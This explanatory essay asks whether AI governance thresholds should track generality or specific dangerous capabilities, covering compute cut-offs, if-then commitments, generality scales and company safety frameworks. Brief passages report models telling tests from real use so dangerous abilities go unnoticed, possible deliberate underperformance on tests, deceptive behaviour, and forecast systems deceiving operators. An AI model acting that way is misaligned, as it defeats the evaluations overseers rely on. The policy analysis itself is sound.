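# Should AI governance thresholds track levels of generality or specific dangerous capabilities?

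## What a governance threshold does and how to judge one

A governance threshold is a rule that attaches a duty or restriction to an AI system, or to the company behind it, once a stated indicator passes a stated value. Legislators, regulators and AI companies need a point at which stricter duties begin because a model that can plan a cyberattack calls for more oversight than a spelling checker. Older fields use such rules widely. American law, for example, puts banks with $250 billion or more in assets under closer supervision and limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million.

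People still disagree about which indicator to use for AI. Some would use generality, the breadth of tasks a system performs well. Others would use specific dangerous abilities, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks or automating AI research.

### The four parts of a threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at the request of the state's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. The rule compares a quantity with a value, and whoever exceeds the value gets more scrutiny. Unpacked, that makes four parts, and the European Union's AI Act supplies an example of each:

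- The indicator is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model.
- The cut-off is 10^25 operations.
- The party bound is the provider of the general-purpose model, not the hospital or bank that later uses it.
- What follows is a set of duties: the provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

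Changing any one part makes a different rule. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same indicator, but its cut-off was ten times higher and its consequences were lighter, mostly reporting. So a critic of "the compute threshold" may be objecting to the indicator, the cut-off or the consequences, and each objection needs its own argument.

Indicators can describe the developer (its head count), the resources used in development (training compute), the model (its score on a test of finding software flaws) or the model's impact (its number of commercial users). Generality and dangerous capability both describe the model, so nobody can measure either directly until there is a model to test.

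### Scope conditions and duty triggers

Thresholds can serve as scope conditions, which determine who or what a set of rules covers, or as duty triggers, which determine when a particular safeguard, report or pause is required. Much of the disagreement over thresholds comes from confusing these two functions.

Training compute shows why the distinction matters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute should serve as an initial filter but should not by itself determine which safeguards a model needs. Its principle is that cruder indicators should trigger lighter and less final duties. If a compute filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some testing and paperwork. The mistake would be far more serious if the filter could block the model's release.

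Capability tests bear much more directly than compute on whether a release is safe. Unlike compute, though, they give no result until training has produced something to test, and by then the developer should already have protected the training run against theft. Compute can therefore be a poor measure of danger and still be the best available filter.

### Risk, capability and proxies

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, sort thresholds by how close the indicator lies to the harm itself.

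A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation guidance, for instance, caps the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI version might limit how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. A capability threshold calls for stronger safeguards once a model has a specified ability, such as giving significant help with cyberattacks. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what a rule is meant to control. Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, because harm also depends on who has access, what they intend and how well society defends itself. Training compute is a less direct proxy, because it correlates loosely with a model's prediction error, which correlates loosely with capability, which correlates loosely with risk.

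Risk thresholds are the most principled of these and the hardest to apply. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write expected harm from one type of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm per success. Take some invented figures. With 10,000 attempts, a 1% success rate and $1 million lost each time, expected harm is $100 million a year. A model that lifts the success rate to 1.5% brings it to $150 million, and a risk threshold would limit the $50 million difference. The sum also runs backwards. If society will accept at most $50 million of added harm, and nothing else changes, the capability threshold belongs where a model raises attackers' success rate by half.

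Koessler and colleagues recommend roughly this procedure: decide how much risk is acceptable, model the paths from ability to harm, and use the result to help set capability thresholds, which then guide most day-to-day decisions. They do not recommend basing the decision solely on risk estimates, and the uncertainty in current estimates supports their caution. Anterola and colleagues use a baseline of $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any figure.

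### If-then rules, and why people write them early

Capability thresholds are usually conditional. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, gives the pattern: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development until it does.

In the primer's example, the "tripwire" is a model's ability to advise someone with no relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The example assumes this person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A developer whose model has this ability may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain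 its weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

The main reason to write the rule before any model has the ability is that strong security and resistance to misuse take a long time to build. With a stated threshold, engineers know what to prepare for and test designers know what to measure. People with opposite forecasts can also agree to the same rule, because someone who expects the ability within a year gets protection soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive has to accept little more than testing.

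A company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to judge the remaining risk acceptable, and Koessler and colleagues argue that limits fixed in advance restrain this kind of reasoning. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* illustrates the point with an imagined 2020 rule requiring a pause once AI systems showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour. According to the post, systems have since met that condition, but companies did not pause.

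The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Carnegie Endowment primer acknowledges that today's lists may name the wrong dangers. A partial remedy for uncertainty about timing is a buffer, which requires safeguards when tests show that a dangerous capability is near, before it is plainly present. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did something similar in 2025, releasing new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

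### Generality, performance and autonomy

Performance is how well a system does a task, usually in comparison with skilled humans. Generality is the breadth of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Autonomy is how far it acts without human direction or approval in a given deployment. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade systems on performance and generality, and treat autonomy as a separate choice that designers and users make. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ.)

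An AI system can rate high on one of generality, autonomy and performance and low on another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score ChatGPT-3.5, which could translate, give advice and write code, at 3 for generality on a scale from 0 to 5. They give it only 2 for autonomy because a person had to start each task and check the output. Morris and colleagues place the ChatGPT of 2023 at the lowest level of AI performance, about equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better across most tasks. By contrast, a Waymo driverless car scores 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists but does nothing else.

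A rule based on only one of these properties will miss systems that are extreme on another. Autonomy is the hardest to regulate at release because it can change afterwards. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that access to new tools can change what an agent can do even when the underlying model stays the same.

### Seven tests for a threshold

Heim and Koessler, like the California report, list features of a good indicator, such as tracking risk, being easy to measure and being available early. Those features and some requirements for any workable rule give seven questions to ask about a proposed threshold.

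1. Does the indicator follow the harm? Training compute does so loosely. Refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite.
2. Can anyone measure it, and can an outsider check the result? *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recalls an earlier New York policy on AI that left companies to decide for themselves whether it covered them. Widespread "null compliance" followed.
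3. Does it fire early enough? Developers can estimate compute before training begins. Test results come after training, and user numbers after release. A duty to handle training data with care cannot hang on a user count.
4. Does it catch dangers nobody listed? A test for weapons advice will not reveal a talent for fraud. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that criteria centred on capability suit poorly the risks that a model's performance alone does not reveal. The EU's answer is a scientific panel that can flag a worrying model even if it falls below every number in the law.
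5. Can someone game it? A developer might lower a benchmark score while keeping the underlying ability, whereas cutting compute generally makes the model worse. The model can also be the source of the problem: Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so that dangerous abilities may go unnoticed.
6. Does it say who must do what? Google DeepMind's 2024 safety framework named worrying levels of capability but left the company to choose the matching safeguards case by case.
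7. Do the people affected understand it? When the California group published a draft, commenters reported confusion over "frontier AI", "foundation models" and "artificial general intelligence", terms that sound interchangeable and are not. Labels also shape what users expect of a machine, which matters a good deal in driving.

No known indicator does well on all seven. The sharpest conflict is between the first two, since the quantities closest to harm are usually the hardest to measure.

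### False alarms and misses

Most risks rise gradually, but a threshold gives only a yes or a no, so it can make two kinds of error. A false alarm puts a duty on a system that did not need it, and a miss leaves a dangerous system without one. Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse, so reducing both requires a better indicator.

A threshold based on company size would make both mistakes at once. By the reasoning in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, it could miss a small but influential firm like China's DeepSeek while covering very large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

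Testing also introduces errors. A model may look more dangerous than it is if it has memorised similar problems, or safer than it is if testers prompted it badly or tested it without the right tools.

A fixed compute cut-off also becomes less accurate over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so the cut-off misses more of the models it should cover. Chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI hardware doubles about every 2.1 years, which brings smaller developers above the cut-off and may burden them for little gain in safety. This is why the California group wants regulators to be able to replace the indicator as well as the number.

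The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what each one triggers. If it triggers a notice to a regulator, many false alarms are acceptable to avoid a single catastrophic miss. If it halts development, each false alarm is expensive, and companies will fight the rule.

### The two positions

One argument for tracking generality is that nobody can list in advance everything that a system able to learn new skills will do. Even developers find abilities they did not anticipate, so any list of dangers lags behind the technology. A measure of breadth does not depend on such a list. The more kinds of task a system handles, the more ways it can lead to harm, including ways that involve several regulators. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that general-purpose agents may spread risks from one domain to another, while specialised ones are unlikely to affect many sectors. A shared scale would also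 give governments and companies a common language. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that without sound measures of general ability, policymakers struggle to write effective rules.

The argument for thresholds based on specific capabilities is that harm comes from particular abilities, such as building a working cyberweapon, rather than from breadth itself. With a threshold on that ability, the developer knows what to test and which safeguard to prepare, and harmless general systems are left alone. Such a threshold can also catch a narrow but dangerous tool that would rank near the bottom of any scale of generality. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes six abilities that could deserve commitments in advance. The California report's default is to match the threshold to the purpose of the rule, which favours capability tests wherever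 the purpose is to prevent misuse.

The disagreement depends on how well breadth predicts any particular danger. If it predicts well, a generality threshold gives early warning that no list of dangerous capabilities can match. If it predicts badly, the threshold produces both false alarms and misses. One rule can also use both kinds of indicator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, suggests a possible design with one threshold for general capabilities and others for particular areas of risk, where crossing any one of them would bring a system under audit.

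## Levels of generality and what they measure

A rule that tracks generality needs a scale for rating systems. The best known is the "Levels of AGI" scheme, which researchers at Google DeepMind posted in 2023. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), the version published by a leading machine-learning conference, reviews nine earlier definitions of AGI and finds faults in most of them. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, often shows only how easily people are fooled. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. This definition leaves out abilities with no clear economic value, and it seems to require that such systems already be in use in the economy. Morris and colleagues propose a series of levels instead of a single threshold for AGI.

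### Performance by breadth

The scheme grades performance on five levels above zero but divides breadth into only two categories, narrow and general. Narrow systems do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below come from the 2023 paper that proposed the scheme.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
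|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
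| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

The percentiles here are relative to adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that means literate, fluent English speakers. Similarly, a system is Competent at programming if it matches the median programmer, which is a much higher bar than matching the median adult.

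A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, though it may do far better on some. Morris and colleagues placed the language models of September 2023 at Level 1 because they wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy. They thought Competent AGI was the closest match to most older ideas of AGI and that reaching it might bring rapid social change. These ratings are out of date because developers have long since replaced the models.

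Six principles lie behind the matrix. According to the authors, a definition of AGI should:

1. look at what a system can do, not how it does it, so that neither consciousness nor human-like thinking is a condition;
2. cover both generality and performance;
3. require cognitive and "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning a skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones;
4. rest on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it;
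5. use realistic tasks that people value, even if these are harder to score than standard tests;
6. mark stages along the way instead of a single endpoint.

Rating systems by their potential suits a regulator, who can do it before release, which a definition based on jobs actually replaced would not allow. But potential can overstate what ordinary users get. "Levels of AGI" rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people. The paper adds that it might be only Competent in practice, since most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. A safety rule should generally use the higher rating, because a determined attacker will learn to write those prompts.

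### Autonomy and the risks at each level

A separate six-level scale of autonomy describes how people and AI divide the work. Greater capability "unlocks" higher autonomy but does not require it, so people could build an AGI and still use it only as a tool.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Capability that makes it likely | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | The human does everything | None | Existing risks only |
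| 1, Tool | The human controls the task and automates the dull parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of industries |
| 2, Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only on request | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3, Collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating AI as a person, rapid social change |
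| 4, Expert | The AI leads, and the human gives guidance or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI | Mass job loss, a widespread sense of purposelessness |
| 5, Agent | The AI acts with full autonomy | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence | Misaligned goals, concentration of power |

Morris and colleagues associate different risks with different performance levels. Below Expert AGI, they expect harm to come mostly from what people do with AI, by accident or from malice. Expert AGI would make fewer mistakes but could displace workers in one industry after another. They place most of the extreme risks at the top two levels, where a system that outperforms its operators at a broad range of tasks might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. They also worry that if systems advance through the levels faster than diplomats and regulators can respond, the first country to reach superintelligence could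 gain a large military advantage.

All of this is reasoned forecasting. The paper contains no data linking levels to harm, and it calls a fuller analysis of each level's risks a critical next step. It also notes that the order in which a system acquires skills may matter, since strong chemical engineering without equally strong ethical reasoning could be a dangerous combination. A system with that combination might still rank as Emerging, so danger may not rise in step with the levels. A capability level also doesn't show how much autonomy a company has granted a system, which may be more than the table would advise.

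### Which tasks, and how many

"Levels of AGI" proposes the matrix but does not include a test for placing systems in it. The paper leaves open which tasks make up generality, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. It does not set a figure such as 90%, but suggests that the right share is probably very high, though below 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too. Since nobody can list everything a general system might do, it calls for a "living benchmark" to which testers can add new tasks.

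An invented example shows how much a system's level depends on these choices. Suppose a test has ten task families, and a system scores at these percentiles of skilled adults: 99, 97, 95, 92, 90, 85, 70, 55, 40 and 20. The k-th highest score determines its level, where k is the number of families multiplied by the required share, rounded up to a whole number.

| Share that must meet the standard | Families needed | Deciding score | Rating |
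|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 40 | Level 1, Emerging |
| 80% | 8 | 55 | Level 2, Competent |
| 50% | 5 | 90 | Level 3, Expert |

The paper's phrase is "most tasks". If that means more than half, the system must meet the standard in six families, so its rating depends on its sixth-highest score, which is 85, and drops back to Level 2. The choice of tasks matters just as much. If the test's designers leave out the two weakest families, the remaining scores are all at least 55, and the system reaches Level 2 even if it has to pass every family left in the test.

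None of these ratings shows whether the 99 is in poetry or hacking. Suppose hacking is the family at 55 and an update raises it to 99. The system has gone from slightly better than the median skilled hacker to the top 1%, yet its rating stays the same under all three rules. Now suppose hacking stays at 55 and the 40, which is in music criticism, rises to 50. Under the 90% rule, the system moves up to Level 2, although it is no more dangerous than before. A duty tied to the level would be triggered by the gain in music criticism but not by the gain in hacking.

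If abilities usually rise together, such cases will be rare. Morris and colleagues also partly address the problem by saying that a leading model's documentation should set out its mix of performance levels. A regulator with that information could see the 99 in hacking, but would then be acting on that score and would not need the overall level.

### Breadth as a matter of degree

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees. Their criticism applies more to Morris and colleagues' matrix than to the text around it. The text defines generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower, but the matrix has only two columns, so a Go program and a fully self-driving car end up in the same column.

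The alternative scale runs from 0 to 5. A system at level 1 has a single speciality, such as one game, and a system at level 2 has mastered a family of related tasks, such as board games. At level 3 it works across domains that call for different mental abilities, at level 4 it covers most human cognitive domains, and at level 5 it covers all of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine this scale with three others, for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, to give each AI agent a profile. The previous section covered autonomy. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter, so an agent in a simulation scores lower than one with equal control over physical objects. Goal complexity measures how well an agent can break a large aim into parts and balance them against each other.

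| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT-3.5 both score 3 for generality, so a threshold on generality alone would have treated them alike. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a computer and carry out long sequences of actions, while ChatGPT-3.5 could only write replies.

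The paper uses each scale for a different decision. Autonomy determines how closely people should supervise an agent, efficacy how strict the safety requirements should be, and goal complexity how hard it will be to check that the agent is doing what its users intended. Generality helps to decide whether rules for one sector are enough or whether they must reach across several, so it is more useful for setting the scope of rules than for measuring danger. The generality scale is still rough, because "operate successfully" has no percentile or pass mark, and the paper says that consistent measurement needs more work.

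Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, supplies a formula. Existing ladders, Chojecki argues, describe progress without giving anyone a way to measure it. In this scheme, raw generality is a simple fraction:

generality = task families in which average quality meets the threshold ÷ all task families

With the ten scores above, generality is 0.8 if the threshold is the 50th percentile and 0.5 if it is the 90th. Using a fraction solves the problem of the two columns, but somebody still has to choose the families and the thresholds. Like the levels, the fraction doesn't show which families a system has passed.

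### A single score or a profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces levels with a percentage. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". The method is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. The score covers ten abilities worth 10 percentage points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Testers give the AI tasks adapted from those that psychologists use with people.

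GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both models' results were very uneven across abilities. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 4 points out of 10 for vision and none for storing new long-term memories, where GPT-4 had also scored zero. Both scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

Because the points are added together, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, and a system with nine perfect abilities and one missing would score 90%. Chojecki combines ten qualities, including planning, tool use and generality, by a weighted geometric mean. This multiplies the scores together, so a zero on any quality makes the total zero. That makes sense if the aim is to test whether a system is truly general. In a safety rule it would have the wrong effect, because a system that is brilliant at hacking but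 can do little else would get a very low score.

The percentage also has a ceiling. A system earns all 10 points for mathematics once it can do what a well-educated adult can, so one that proves new theorems scores no higher. Hendrycks and colleagues say they set out to measure human-level ability, not the superhuman combination of everyone's expertise, and they warn that the score does not directly predict automation. Expert skill in building cyberweapons would be above the ceiling, and it fits none of the ten abilities.

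*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's successor to the levels, assesses ten faculties separately and assigns no overall level. Three of its authors were among the eight who wrote the 2023 paper. The faculties are perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. Under the framework, even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions.

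The new comparison group changes what a percentile means. On a test of coding knowledge, the 2023 scheme would compare a system with people who can code, while the 2026 framework would compare it with a cross-section of adults, most of whom cannot. A regulator who set a rule's threshold at the 50th percentile under one scheme could not use the same number under the other.

Researchers still have to build much of the new test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* identifies large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many good existing tests are also public, so models may have seen the answers in training. Google DeepMind therefore announced a contest to produce new tests when it released the framework in March 2026.

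Two other features of the framework limit how a regulator could use its results. It leaves out a system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks, which are meant to be measured separately. It also calls for testing whole systems, including their tools and surrounding software, so one model can have different profiles in different products.

OpenAI's scale is much simpler than any of these. According to PYMNTS, the company showed it to employees on 9 July 2024 and planned to share it with investors and other outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the five stages:

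1. Chatbots, which use conversational language.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organisation.

OpenAI put itself at the first stage and said it was close to the second, which Quartz described as basic problem-solving at the level of someone with a doctorate but no tools. The stages measure different things. Reasoning is a skill, acting for a user over several days is a form of autonomy, and doing an organisation's work is a matter of scale. A system also need not reach the stages in order. AlphaFold, for example, helps scientists make discoveries but cannot hold a conversation. None of the five stages is called AGI, and Goldman (2024) asked where it was on the scale in the headline of *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*.

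### Who certifies a level

If a level has legal force, somebody has to assign it. Google DeepMind's researchers rated their own company's Bard and Gemini on a scale they had written, and OpenAI announced where it stood on its own set of stages. Self-rating does little harm in a research paper or a staff meeting, but once legal duties depend on the rating, the same company may want a low one to limit regulation and a high one to raise money.

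*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes a way to examine any definition of AGI before a government relies on it. The method combines five criteria, such as whether competent people could agree on the result of a test, with an audit of the institutions behind the definition. The audit covers who wrote the definition, who has a material interest in the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, who can check or appeal the decision, and who may revise the definition.

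On the five criteria, Google DeepMind's levels score well for making breadth explicit and for specifying what part autonomy plays. They get only partial marks for being testable, specifying the comparison group and staying stable over time. According to the audit, the choice of tests, certification and revision all remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme. Aguilera Briones considers a standard written by the firm it regulates suspect whatever its technical quality, but does not take these ties as evidence that the laboratory bent its ratings. One person did all the scoring, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that independent scorers have yet to test the method, so the marks are best read as a reasoned opinion.

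The same paper shows that whether a model counts as AGI can depend heavily on the definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, roughly the same generation of models could count as AGI if the test was to beat people at a favourable selection of tasks, but rated only Emerging on Google DeepMind's levels. They fell well short on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. They also fell short on a set of puzzles that measure how efficiently a system learns something new. People find these puzzles easy, but the best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% of the private set. Better information about the models would not have settled whether they were AGI, because the definitions measure different things.

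Some features that make sense in research become loopholes in regulation. Morris and colleagues write that to show a system falls short of a level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. That is reasonable caution for scientists who do not want to announce AGI too early, but a company could use the same argument to escape a legal duty. Under the 90% rule in the worked example, a developer could keep a system at Level 1 by leaving two of the ten families weak, without weakening its most dangerous skills. Whoever adds tasks to the living benchmark can also change which companies the law covers.

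Independent testing would deal with part of this. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls for an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results, which the 2023 paper did not require. Hendrycks and colleagues let anyone assess an AI by hand against their list of tasks, which makes checking easy but could leave a regulator with several conflicting scores. Someone still has to decide which test outside testers should use. Aguilera Briones argues that a country may reasonably adopt a definition from abroad, provided it can audit the definition, help revise it, certify results itself, and drop the definition if it no longer serves the public.

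### What each scheme is for

Aguilera Briones distinguishes four uses for a definition of AGI. A definition that works well for one may work badly for another. For coordination, it has to provide a shared vocabulary, and some vagueness is tolerable. For forecasting, it should follow trends that researchers can measure. For "risk-gating", it should trigger protective action early, even if that causes false alarms. For adjudication, it must produce a verdict that independent evaluators can agree on and interested parties cannot capture.

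Most of these scales are meant for coordination or for tracking progress. Morris and colleagues hoped theirs would provide a common language, as the levels of driving automation do for cars. OpenAI used its stages to tell employees how far it thought it had come. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to show the distance between current AI and a human mind. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wrote with governance in mind, but their profiles are a guide to the kind of oversight an agent needs and set no cut-offs. Chojecki does set firm cut-offs, but a system that passes them earns more autonomy, whereas a safety threshold would require more safeguards for the same result. Developers would want to pass Chojecki's cut-offs but stay below a safety threshold, so a test designed to prevent inflated scores may do nothing to catch a system that underperforms on purpose.

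Morris and colleagues nevertheless argue that levels help policymakers. Shared definitions would let governments write clear criteria and compare models from different companies. Levels also draw attention to risks that arrive well before AGI, which people may neglect if they argue only about AGI itself. And if each level had its own tests and list of risks, officials could prepare for the next one. The argument about attention is the most convincing, because it holds even if the boundaries between levels are rough. Preparing for the next level depends on a reliable link between levels and risks, which the paper does not establish.

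Morris and colleagues propose linking their levels of AGI to specific risks and remedies by adding items on dangerous capabilities to any future AGI test. The items would correspond to the Responsible Scaling Policy that the AI company Anthropic published while they were finishing the paper, which ties safety levels to particular dangerous capabilities and to the safeguards each level requires. Morris and colleagues lean towards including dangerous skills because most also have legitimate uses, though they warn that malicious developers could use a public test to train for them. A regulator could then attach safeguards directly to the results on dangerous capabilities and use the general level as background.

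## Triggers based on specific dangerous capabilities

Each leading AI company already has a frontier safety framework, a published policy that sets thresholds for particular capabilities and specifies the safeguards a model needs once it crosses them. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The companies adopted these policies voluntarily, though some governments have since begun to require them.

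### From a threat to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a capability trigger works. The process starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI system to cause severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses they exploit, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. A good scenario also identifies the bottlenecks, where help from AI would matter most.

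OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability only if it has a plausible route to harm and tests can measure it. The harm must also be severe, out of reach with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI decided that political persuasion did not fit these criteria and deals with it through other policies.

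The next step is to define the model ability that would enable the threat. If most would-be attackers can't make a biological weapon because they lack expertise, the ability to watch for is supplying that expertise to a novice. OpenAI defines two thresholds for each danger. A model at the High threshold makes an existing kind of severe harm significantly more likely, while one at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented route to harm.

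OpenAI runs fast, automated tests on every covered model before release, and decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold. Slower "deep dives" can include attacks by human experts, outside evaluations and laboratory studies. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and they give it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the capability they measure as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

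A high score alone does not set off the trigger. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with the other evidence, then finds that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or asks for a deep dive. OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders. This process differs considerably from the simple decision rule described in the first section, because people must judge whether a score should have consequences.

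If the model has crossed the threshold, the company must choose safeguards and show that they work. These may include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, restricting access to trusted people and limiting what the model can access. OpenAI requires such safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold, along with security against theft during development. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model.

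Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an "alert threshold" to warn that a model may reach the real threshold before the next full assessment. If analysis then shows that the model is still far from dangerous, Google may reset the alert threshold. Resetting it keeps the warning useful, but also lets a company change a threshold that its own model has just crossed.

### Three companies' thresholds

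The table summarises the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's text is the oldest, from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and applied it to a new model that September.

| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
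|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Novel weapons: replaces scarce world-class experts, so that a well-funded team could develop weapons with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | No threshold in its table |
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention | High: removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
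| Google DeepMind | Tracked level: gives people with low to medium resources help that creates a material risk of significant harm. Critical level: gives them help that results in added expected harm "at severe scale" | Critical level: gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

All three companies' biological thresholds address models that supply expertise an attacker lacks, but they measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google against a world without generative AI. Fixing the baseline in the past stops a threshold from rising each time a more capable public model is released.

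Competitors' models can still affect the safeguards. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind may likewise conclude that its model adds little risk because others already offer the same ability with few protections. In both cases the threshold stays the same, but the company can apply weaker safeguards to a model that crosses it.

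The companies disagree more about which dangers belong on the list. Google has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's framework leaves out. A model that was exceptional at hacking would cross a threshold at OpenAI and Google but none of the misuse thresholds in Anthropic's table. Anthropic's other thresholds concern automated research and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. This disagreement gives some support to the case for measuring generality, because three companies, each with its own specialists, chose different dangers to list.

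OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also attach different consequences to their thresholds. OpenAI's policy requires it to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. For its critical biological and cyber levels, Google recommends security that can withstand insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse. It also makes recommendations for the whole industry, but does not commit to following them if other companies do not.

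### What a model can do and what harm it adds

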